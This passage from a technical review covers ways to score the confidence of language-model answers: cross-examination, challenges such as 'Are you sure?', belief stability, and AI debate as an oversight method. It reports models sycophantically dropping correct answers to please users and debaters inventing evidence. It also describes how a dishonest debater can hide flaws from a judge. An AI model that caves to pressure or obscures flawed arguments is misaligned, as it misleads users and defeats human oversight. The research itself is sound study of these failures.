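An examination produces a yes-or-no verdict. Cohen and colleagues mention producing a probability only as a possible extension, but there are two simple ways to get one.

The first is to repeat the examination and use the share of acceptances. Suppose an upstream model gives 10,000 answers, of which 7,000 are right, and the examiner accepts each right answer 90% of the time. Of the 3,000 wrong answers, 600 come from consistent false beliefs. The examiner can't tell these from right answers, so it accepts them 90% of the time too. It accepts each of the other 2,400 only 20% of the time. Three examinations of every answer would be expected to give these results:

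| Acceptances | Raw score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 5,103 | 457 | 91.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1,701 | 376 | 81.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 189 | 938 | 16.8% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 7 | 1,229 | 0.6% |

One examination catches 66% of the wrong answers, and the majority verdict of three catches 72%. Repetition also raises AUROC from 0.78 to 0.88. But the raw score isn't a probability: its ECE is about 0.10, and answers with a score of 1.00 are wrong 8% of the time. The last column gives the calibrated scores, which in practice have to be estimated from past answers.

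More repetitions would add little. Even after a hundred examinations per answer, the 600 false beliefs would still be mixed in with the right answers, which limits AUROC to 0.90 and the accuracy of the top group to 92.1%. Someone who treated the three acceptances as independent evidence and multiplied the odds each time would report 97.7% confidence. In the 2023 tests, repeated examinations differed only because the examiner sampled new follow-up questions each time. Varying the opening questions too would probably make the repetitions more informative.

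The second way is to use the probability that the examiner assigns to the word "correct" when it gives its verdict. This is P(True) with the examination added to the prompt. It takes only one examination, but it needs access to token probabilities. If the examiner explains its reasoning before the verdict, the probability will tend to be close to 0 or 1, because the explanation already determines the verdict.

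Examinations that end without a verdict need their own score. With ChatGPT in both roles, 14.8% ended without one. Its majority votes rejected about a third of all claims on average, so these cases may account for roughly two-fifths of its rejections. BSDetector, as described by Wang and Zhang (2026) in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, asks a model whether an answer is correct and scores "not sure" as 0.5. A better score would be the share of past answers rated "not sure" that turned out to be right.

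### Later tests

Two later papers used cross-examination as a baseline, and both got weaker results. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) included it in *TruthTorchLM*, a software library of over 30 methods for predicting whether an answer is true. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which splits a response into short factual claims and scores each one. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA. The 2023 values are calculated from the published results for a single examination.

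| Year | Upstream model | Cross-examination | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3 | 0.80 | not tested |
| 2023 | LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | not tested |
| 2025 | Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 2026 | Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

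The 2026 result for Llama-3.1-8B looks especially bad. Its ECE was 0.288 and its Brier score was 0.366, worse than the 0.25 it would get if every answer were given a score of 0.5. One possible reason is a weak examiner. Cohen and colleagues warned that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters might not be able to run an examination, and they used ChatGPT to examine the small model in their own study. Abbasli and colleagues describe the baseline as five rounds of two model calls each, but they don't name the examiner or explain how they converted its verdicts into numerical scores.

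If a score is always 0 or 1, its ECE and Brier score are equal, because both are the share of wrong verdicts. Llama's ECE and Brier score differ, so its scores must have included values in between. For Qwen2.5-7B, both are 0.242 and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, as would happen if every answer got the same verdict. That looks more like a fault in the setup than a finding about cross-examination.

Other methods also did badly on Llama's TriviaQA answers. The eight that Abbasli and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.638, and cross-examination came second. Errors in marking the answers would pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5, and the 2023 researchers had removed many such errors by hand. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Abbasli and colleagues note that rescaling token probabilities leaves their ranking unchanged, yet they report that the AUROC falls from 0.532 to 0.495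 after Platt scaling.

The TruthfulQA results are even less reliable. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and cross-examination scored an AUROC of 0.414 on Llama's answers, worse than chance. The paper also reports the average error rate among the answers that remain as the least confident are discarded. For Llama, this is between 0.001 and 0.007 under every method. With about 400 test questions, that means only a handful of answers, perhaps two or three, were marked wrong, and an AUROC based on so few errors is almost meaningless. A model of this size is also very unlikely to avoid nearly every misconception, so the marking is probably at fault.

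The same problem undermines a result in favour of cross-examination. On GPT-4o's TruthfulQA answers, cross-examination had an ECE of 0.112, compared with 0.412 for the claim-by-claim method. Abbasli and colleagues credit the lower ECE to cross-examination's active search for contradictions, but if nearly all the answers counted as right, an examiner could get a low ECE just by accepting most of them.

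The 2025 test is better evidence. On TriviaQA, cross-examination ranked answers clearly worse than stated confidence, which needs no examiner. It also did worse than semantic entropy, a score based on repeated answers, which reached an AUROC of 0.80 on Llama-3-8B and 0.81 on GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4o-mini's answers to grade-school math problems, cross-examination scored 0.77, better than stated confidence (0.65) and semantic entropy (0.74) but worse than P(True) (0.83).

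This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 results, because Cohen and colleagues never compared their method with a stated confidence percentage or with repeated sampling. Many of their examinations included a rephrased version of the original question. For example, GPT-3 claimed that Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb, but when the examiner asked where he was born, it answered Oranienbaum, Russia. Repeated sampling gets much of the same information without an examiner. Cross-examination is worth the extra calls only if the other questions expose errors that repeated sampling would miss, and the 2025 results give little sign of that on trivia.

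### Other ways to look for contradictions

Some later methods rely less on the examiner's judgement. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) checks a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question. The system breaks the question and explanation into simple subject-predicate-object statements. It then uses these to write yes-or-no questions and the replies a consistent model would give. A checker compares the expected replies with the model's actual ones. The share of mismatches could serve as a score, without the need for an overall verdict. But it would measure whether the model's replies are consistent with its explanation, so a wrong answer with a consistent explanation would not be flagged.

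*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) presents DiverseAgentEntropy, a method that uses no examiner. It writes several different questions that depend on the same fact and gives each to a separate copy of the upstream model. It then pairs copies that disagree about the fact, shows each the other's question and answer, and lets them change their answers. The method weights the final answers by stability. After R rounds, a copy that changed its answer r times gets a weight proportional to R − r + 1.

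Suppose five copies talk for four rounds. Three end on answer A, having changed 0, 0 and 1 times, and two end on B, having changed 1 and 4 times. The weights are 5, 5 and 4 for A and 4 and 1 for B, so A gets 14/19, or 0.74, compared with 0.60 in a simple vote. The method's uncertainty score is the entropy of these shares, which measures how widely they are spread. Feng and colleagues report that the method improves AUROC over methods based on repeated answers by 3.8% on PopQA, 5.2% on TruthfulQA and 7.5% on FreshQA. Wang and Zhang later compared 24 methods on newer models, including GPT-5-mini, but did not test this method or cross-examination.

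Feng and colleagues also tried the method on 50 questions that the model definitely couldn't answer. In 36% of cases the copies never agreed, and in 54% they settled on "I don't know". In the other 10% they agreed on a wrong answer, which the method would score as certain.

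## Testing whether the answer survives contradiction

Cross-examination needs an examiner to write questions and interpret the replies. A much simpler challenge is to tell the upstream model that it may be wrong and see whether it keeps its answer. This requires only a fixed sentence, such as "Are you sure?", and no second model.

Surviving contradiction is evidence for an answer only if right answers survive more often than wrong ones. If a model keeps 90% of both when challenged, the confidence score stays at the base rate of correct answers, however firmly the model defends its answer.

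### The FlipFlop experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran this test, which they called the FlipFlop experiment, on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model chose a label or option in one of seven tasks, such as judging whether a summary agrees with its source. A simulated user then challenged the answer. If the model's reply neither confirmed nor changed its choice, the user asked for a final answer.

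Over 67,640 conversations, the models flipped 46% of their answers on average and lost 17 points of accuracy. Flipping was therefore a bad way to correct answers, but it still gave some information about which were wrong, because all ten models flipped wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 flipped 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its first answers were right 88.4% of the time on average, so the original answer was right roughly 91% of the time when GPT-4 kept it and 72% of the time when it flipped.

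The wording of the challenge changed how many answers flipped but hardly changed the ranking. The AUROC column below follows from the two published rates.

| Challenge | Right answers flipped | Wrong answers flipped | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | 0.55 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | 0.56 |
| User claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | 0.57 |
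| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | 0.56 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | 0.57 |

Llama-3-8B did much the same on BoolQ, where a prompt to find fault made it reject more answers of both kinds.

A flip can also reflect a bias toward one label. On a set of yes-or-no legal questions, 99.8% of Llama-2-7B's flips went from "yes" to "no", but only 0.5% of PaLM-Bison's did. With models like these, confidence scores based on survival and calibrated on a batch of mostly "yes" answers could be misleading on a batch of mostly "no" answers.

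### The Certainty Robustness Benchmark

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the test on four newer models. They took 200 questions with a single correct answer from the mathematics and reasoning parts of LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit overlap with training data. After each first answer, they tried three separate follow-ups: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. They marked the answers by hand without knowing which model had written them.

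| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept almost all of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but abandoned 71% of them when told it was wrong. Neither challenge was milder for both models, so a user can't measure how often one model's answers survive a challenge and apply the result to another model. Each challenge was also tested with only one wording, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 reacts badly to doubt in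 general or to that particular question.

Saadat and Nemzer summarise these results in a robustness score from 0 to 100. Each question earns one point for a right first answer and one for a right second answer, and the total is divided by four. The score is only the average of accuracy before and after the challenge, although the paper presents it as capturing the full pattern of changes. A model that turned 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right would score the same as if it had changed nothing, so the counts in the table are more useful.

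### From survival to confidence

GPT-5.2 started with 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones. After "Are you sure?", 61 of the right answers were still right and 61 of the wrong ones were still wrong. If those 61 wrong answers hadn't changed, a surviving answer would be right 61 times out of 122, or 50% of the time. The base rate was 66.5%, so survival would lower confidence. The same calculation gives these results for all four models:

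| Model | Base rate | Right, if it survives "Are you sure?" | Right, if it survives "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 50.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 67.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 36.8% | 35.1% |

The last two columns are lower bounds. Saadat and Nemzer's tables record only whether each answer was right or wrong, so a wrong answer that changed to a different wrong answer appears to have survived. Removing such answers from the count would raise every percentage.

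The correction could reverse the conclusion for GPT-5.2. If at least 31 of the 61 answers that stayed wrong had changed to a different wrong answer, surviving the challenge would raise confidence in an answer instead of lowering it. This is quite plausible. GPT-5.2 changed 54% of its right answers, and it would be odd if it had changed only 9% of its wrong ones, especially as every model in the FlipFlop experiment changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. If it changed 70% of its wrong answers, about 20 would survive, and a surviving answer would be right 75% of the time. The published counts allow an AUROC anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Claude's 39.6% is uncertain for the same reason, since it would rise to the base rate if 38 of the 58 answers that stayed wrong had changed.

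Gemini's result doesn't depend on hidden changes. Even at the lower bound, survival raises confidence in an answer, though only by about three points under "Are you sure?", because nearly all of Gemini's answers survive. Changes are rarer and more informative. Only two of the nine recorded after that question were from right answers, so an answer that Gemini abandons is right at most 22% of the time. But the other seven were only a fraction of its 31 wrong answers.

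Asking for a number seems to have worked better on GPT-5.2. Saadat and Nemzer added a model's stated confidence to its score when its answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543 points. It would have scored 6,600 by stating a confidence of 100 every time, so its average confidence must have been at least 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For Claude, the gap was at least 24 points. Gemini scored highest, with 13,795, which Saadat and Nemzer interpret as the best calibration. But it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time, so its score is no evidence that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

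### Why models give way or hold on

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Saadat and Nemzer attribute it to training on human ratings, since raters may prefer a polite concession to a correct answer that sounds stubborn. Laban and colleagues suggest that users in training conversations may object mostly when the model has made a mistake, so the model learns to change its answer whenever someone objects. That habit would often serve real users well, but it fails with an automatic challenger that objects to every answer, because the objection then contains no information about whether the answer is right.

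To test this idea, Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 10,000 artificial conversations, half of which required it to change its answer. Their best version reduced the loss of accuracy from 9.5 points to 3.8. Training on one task with one challenge increased the loss to 17.3 points, even though the model almost stopped apologising. They also point out that a model trained never to change its answer would lose no accuracy. Such a model would be useless for a confidence score, because every answer would survive the challenge.

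Models can also be too attached to an answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studies both tendencies, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then reported another model's choice and accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers invented the other model so that they could set its advice and accuracy. In half the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx".

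When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed its choice 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. With a visible answer and no advice, it never changed its choice, and its confidence (taken from token probabilities) was 0.21 too high on average. Hiding the answer almost eliminated this overconfidence. Gemma wasn't simply copying the visible answer, because when the researchers replaced its right answers with wrong ones on an easy task about even numbers, it changed 74.5% of them, compared with 8.8% when its own right answers were visible. A system that asks the same model for a second opinion should therefore probably hide the first answer.

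Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option, the odds that Gemma is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.30/0.70, or 1.7. Its confidence should therefore fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires after opposing advice and 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, a drop 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch answers.

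The adviser's accuracy set a fairly sharp limit on which answers survived. An ideal reasoner would switch only when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was much higher than that:

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence at which an ideal reasoner stops switching | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
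|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should change nothing.

These thresholds help explain why an answer's survival is informative. Gemma's confidence before the challenge ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88, and its low-confidence answers were the ones that flipped. But a single challenge shows only whether the confidence was above or below the threshold, while token probabilities would give the confidence itself. Where a company withholds those probabilities, a user could in principle narrow down the confidence by varying the adviser's stated accuracy. If an answer survives a 60% adviser but not a 70% one, its confidence would lie between the thresholds for those two accuracies. This would need testing on other models,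 because they don't all respond the same way. GPT-4o showed both of Gemma's biases, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice.

Survival and stated confidence may also not be fully independent. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that token probabilities track whether an answer is correct, while the percentage a model states is closer to a measure of how ready it is to commit to the answer. If survival also depends on commitment, a stated confidence of 95% and an answer that doesn't change under challenge should count as a single piece of evidence.

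### Stability among other beliefs

A model can give two answers with the same confidence, yet one may be easier to change than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tries to measure that difference without challenging the model. In its example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also gives some support to "Oslo is in Sweden". The belief about Oslo is then more fragile because it conflicts with another claim the model treats as plausible.

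Their measure, graded belief stability, considers every other statement that the model doesn't disbelieve. For each one, it asks whether the original belief would still be probable enough to count as a belief if that statement were true:

stability of P = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here t is the threshold for belief. If the probability of P given x stays above t for 88 of 100 statements x, the stability of P is 0.88. Dies and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and sorts a statement into true, false or neither. They estimate the conditional probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. The method requires access to the model's internals,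 so it can't be used on a model available only through a company's interface.

One study tested 12 open models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. A belief's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To see whether the remaining variation affected behaviour, the study paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged each belief three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The effects were small, with a median difference in movement per challenge of between 0.011 and 0.026 on a probability scale, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations.

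Dies and colleagues warn that their challenges do not directly estimate the stability they define. A user's objection isn't one of the statements x in the formula, and the change after it doesn't measure Pr(P given x). The experiment tests only whether the two kinds of stability tend to go together. Movement counts both rises and falls in confidence, so it isn't a flip rate. A model that resists all evidence against a false belief would also score as highly stable. Using stability as a confidence score would require showing that stable answers are right more often than unstable ones with the same initial probability, which this experiment didn't measure.

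### Giving the model a reason

A reasoned counterargument gives the model something to check, unlike a bare contradiction, so in theory the model could reject bad arguments and accept good ones. Its response would then depend on the content of the challenge as well as on its own confidence. But a fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade the model to abandon a right one that it would have kept after a bare contradiction.

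*Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model Vicuna correctly calculated that someone had 19 eyeshadow colours left. A user replied with a calculation that confused makeup sets with colours and arrived at 11. Vicuna praised the user's arithmetic and agreed.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by arguing for a wrong answer whenever the model was right and for the right answer whenever it was wrong. After two rounds, they measured how often the final answer was right in each case and averaged the two rates. A model that always keeps its answer, or always switches to the one argued for, scores 0.5. When each question has only two possible answers, this average equals the AUROC of survival.

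The AFICE method trains a model to hold answers it is confident in and yield on the others. To estimate confidence, it first samples the beginnings of 20 answers, and a small network predicts from the model's internal activations how much the answers vary in meaning. AFICE then adjusts the estimate according to how probable the chosen answer is relative to the samples. Next, it prepares five replies to a counterargument, ranging from complete refusal to complete agreement. Training favours three of these replies over the other two: the firmest three if the answer is in the top third for confidence, the moderate three if it is in the middle third, and the most yielding three if it is in the bottom third.

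| Average of the two rates | Mathematics | Formal logic | Common sense | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.516 | 0.630 | 0.515 | 0.502 |
| Vicuna 7B with AFICE | 0.623 | 0.744 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.598 |
| LLaMA-3 8B with semantic entropy | 0.608 | 0.733 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| LLaMA-3 8B with AFICE | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.742 |

Without training, both models scored close to 0.5 on common-sense questions, even though the arguments favoured the truth exactly when the models were wrong. For these small models, arguments alone did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't test bare contradictions, so the results can't show whether those work better or worse than arguments. A proper comparison would use both kinds of challenge on the same model and the same answers, and measure how often right and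 wrong answers change.

AFICE improved every average in the table, but semantic entropy, the score based on repeated answers, gave LLaMA-3 much of the same gain without the extra training. On formal logic the two methods differed by only 0.019. AFICE also has to estimate confidence before training the model to act on that estimate, so someone who only wants a confidence score could use the estimate directly and skip both the training and the argument.

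The test is also easier than most real checks, because Zhao and colleagues used the answer key to decide which side to argue. A challenger without the key would have to argue against both right and wrong answers, and AFICE's results don't show how well surviving that challenge would distinguish them.

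## Opposing arguments weighed by a judge

Zhao and colleagues needed an answer key to decide which side to argue. Without a key, a system can have one model argue for the answer and another argue against it, either by pointing out faults or by defending a rival answer. The two sides usually take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and then a judge, either a person or a third model, states how likely the answer is to be right. Some systems have no judge and instead calculate a score from a graph of the arguments, or have the debaters answer again and combine their votes.

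A probability is more useful than a verdict because some debates don't show which answer is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked human judges, who had limited access to the text under debate, for probabilities so that they could express low confidence when they learned little. The paper argues that debate is still useful in these cases, as long as judges are not confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit.

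### Why a lie should be harder to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The paper's central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest answers should win, and models trained by debating each other should learn to give them.

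One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims a total for the primes up to about a million and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime. The judge does almost no work but will still detect a false total if Bob picks a wrong half every time.

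Irving and colleagues compare debate with results in computational complexity. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle the problems in the class NP. With the same computing power and a debate of many rounds, the judge can in theory decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. They call this an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that limit.

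The argument depends on several conditions. The challenger must be able to identify which half is wrong, so it needs to be about as capable as the model it opposes. The judge must be able to settle the last disputed step, and must accept that one refuted step defeats the whole argument. There must also be genuine evidence, because nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues also worry that people may favour arguments for what they already believe.

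Debate doesn't work well for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. The proposed solution is for debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

The proposal is also mainly a training method. Irving and colleagues suggest that, once trained, a model can answer without a debate. A confidence score, however, needs a debate about each answer, and most of the tests below used models with no special training in debate.

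The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one. About half of the gain over random pixels therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit, which also narrowed the judge's choice from ten digits to two.

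Neither player could show a false pixel. This condition is much harder to meet in a debate in words, because language models can invent quotations and test results. Players could also reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, which helped the liar because the honest player couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line. This is probably why most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

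### Accuracy after a debate

By 2024, researchers could test debates between language models in ordinary language. Khan and colleagues had models debate the answers to questions about a passage that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser on all of them. Debate reliably made the judges more accurate than they were alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic tasks, the results were mixed.

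A judge checking an upstream model's output can often see everything the debaters can. The programming and puzzle tests by Elasky and colleagues, in which a critic helped in three of five pairings, are therefore a closer guide here than the 88% result.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They marked claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness" as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They judged each claim again after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions.

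In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides to a judge. In the comparison, a single copy advised the judge and argued for an assigned side, which was wrong about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions. The judge's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single copy.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards debate. All 68 judges took part in the single-adviser sessions, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% avoids this problem because it compares the debate judges' results with their own earlier ones. But some of them might have improved just by thinking about the claim again.

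A false argument can be persuasive when nobody opposes it. In the 140 single-adviser sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. True arguments persuaded judges more often. In the 83 sessions where the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, the judge switched 74.7% of the time.

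An opposing argument reduced this damage for some judges. Those with mainstream views switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, changes in judgement did not differ significantly between the two formats.

### Calibration after a debate

The results for the judges' confidence differ from those for their accuracy. The last column of the table below, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score for assigning every judgement in a row a confidence equal to that row's average accuracy.

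| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After a debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before a single adviser | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After a single adviser | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate improved the Brier score by 0.041, of which 0.023 came from higher accuracy and 0.018 from confidence that matched the judgements better. The single adviser reduced the judges' accuracy only slightly but made their confidence far worse, increasing the gap between the last two columns from 0.029 to 0.095.

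Even after a debate, the judges' confidence was less useful than the constant. They were overconfident in both formats, especially when they claimed more than 80% confidence. Some gave ratings below 40 on a two-way choice, which taken literally means they thought the other option was more likely. They may have used the scale to express how strongly they felt.

Model judges were about as accurate as human judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the claims correctly after a debate. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave the model the background and beliefs of a human judge and told the debaters about them. These figures don't show whether a model judge's stated probabilities would be calibrated. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on whether the correct side spoke first, so running each debate in both orders and averaging the scores would be sensible.

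A judge's probability must also reflect the upstream model's base rate. The judge sees arguments for both sides however accurate the upstream model is, so a debate can make a very reliable answer look about as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose a judge is calibrated on debates about answers that are right half the time, and gives one answer 0.70. The debate has multiplied the odds that the answer is right by 7/3. If another upstream model is right 90% of the time, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 21 to 1, or 95%. An answer from that model that the judge scores at 0.30 would still be right 79% of the time, provided that debates are equally informative about both upstream models.

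### Panels of judges

A single judge may be biased, so some systems use several. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model judge each item, read each other's reasoning and judge again, for up to ten rounds. The debate stopped early if all seven copies agreed. Otherwise, a majority vote at the end decided the result.

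Hu and colleagues prove that discussion is more accurate than an immediate majority vote under certain assumptions. One is that the judges' responses are independent once the underlying interpretation of the task is fixed, which is unlikely for copies of one model. In their tests, discussion was more accurate in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, equally accurate in one and less accurate in six. Most of the differences were within the margin of error. With discussion, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 4.1 points on a test of judging how well responses follow instructions, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on a set of reasoning problems.

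Discussion also makes the judges' votes less useful as a confidence score. On JudgeBench, a test of judging model answers, the panels had mostly converged by the second round, with either all seven judges right or all seven wrong. If every panel ends up unanimous, an answer with all seven votes is no more likely to be right than the average answer. Votes taken before the discussion would probably rank answers better.

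To save money, Hu and colleagues also developed a rule for ending the discussions early. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fit a smooth distribution to those counts. They stop when the distribution's cumulative curve has moved by less than 0.05 at every point for two rounds in a row. This rule ended the discussions after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with all ten rounds.

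Counting how many judges are correct requires an answer key, so a user can't apply the rule to decide when to stop on a new question. They can instead apply it to a sample of questions with known answers, then use the resulting number of rounds for similar questions. The rule also measures only whether the verdicts have settled, and wrong verdicts can be just as stable as correct ones.

### The debaters' own confidence

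Debaters can be overconfident, so their own estimates may not replace a judge's, even though collecting them would take less computation. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the average should have been 50%, but it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or more.

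The models remained overconfident when they debated copies of themselves, and their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. The reminder removed most of the overconfidence, and no debate in that version ended with both sides above 75%.

These numbers measure a debater's belief that it will win, and a policy question may have no correct answer to compare them with. The prompt described the ratings as bets in dollars. Someone who thinks a win is only 60% likely might reasonably bet heavily at even odds, so some of the excess may reflect the wording. Each model also gave its last rating after reading its opponent's earlier speeches but before reading the final one.

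If both sides exaggerate equally, the difference between their ratings could still be informative. The averages from Prasad and Nguyen don't show whether the more confident side tended to win. Even if it did, basing a confidence score on the difference would require evidence that the more confident side tends to be right.

Token probabilities can be used to estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-4o-mini, the defender, argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and another, the challenger, disputed its reading. A GPT-5-mini judge then flagged serious failures in their reasoning, such as invented evidence or contradictions. The debaters' token probabilities identified these failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the defender but only 0.634 for the challenger.

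Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best for each role, so both figures are probably too high. A flagged failure also isn't the same as a wrong essay score. Still, the difference between the roles is a reason not to compare two debaters directly. Through most of a response, the defender's token probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the challenger's, so a rule that trusted the more confident side would favour the defender even when the challenger was right.

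### Giving probabilities to the parts of an argument

In the prime-counting game, Bob loses if he can't say which half is wrong. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by dividing an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. Both debaters may know the argument has a flaw, but Bob can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in 2020 experiments.

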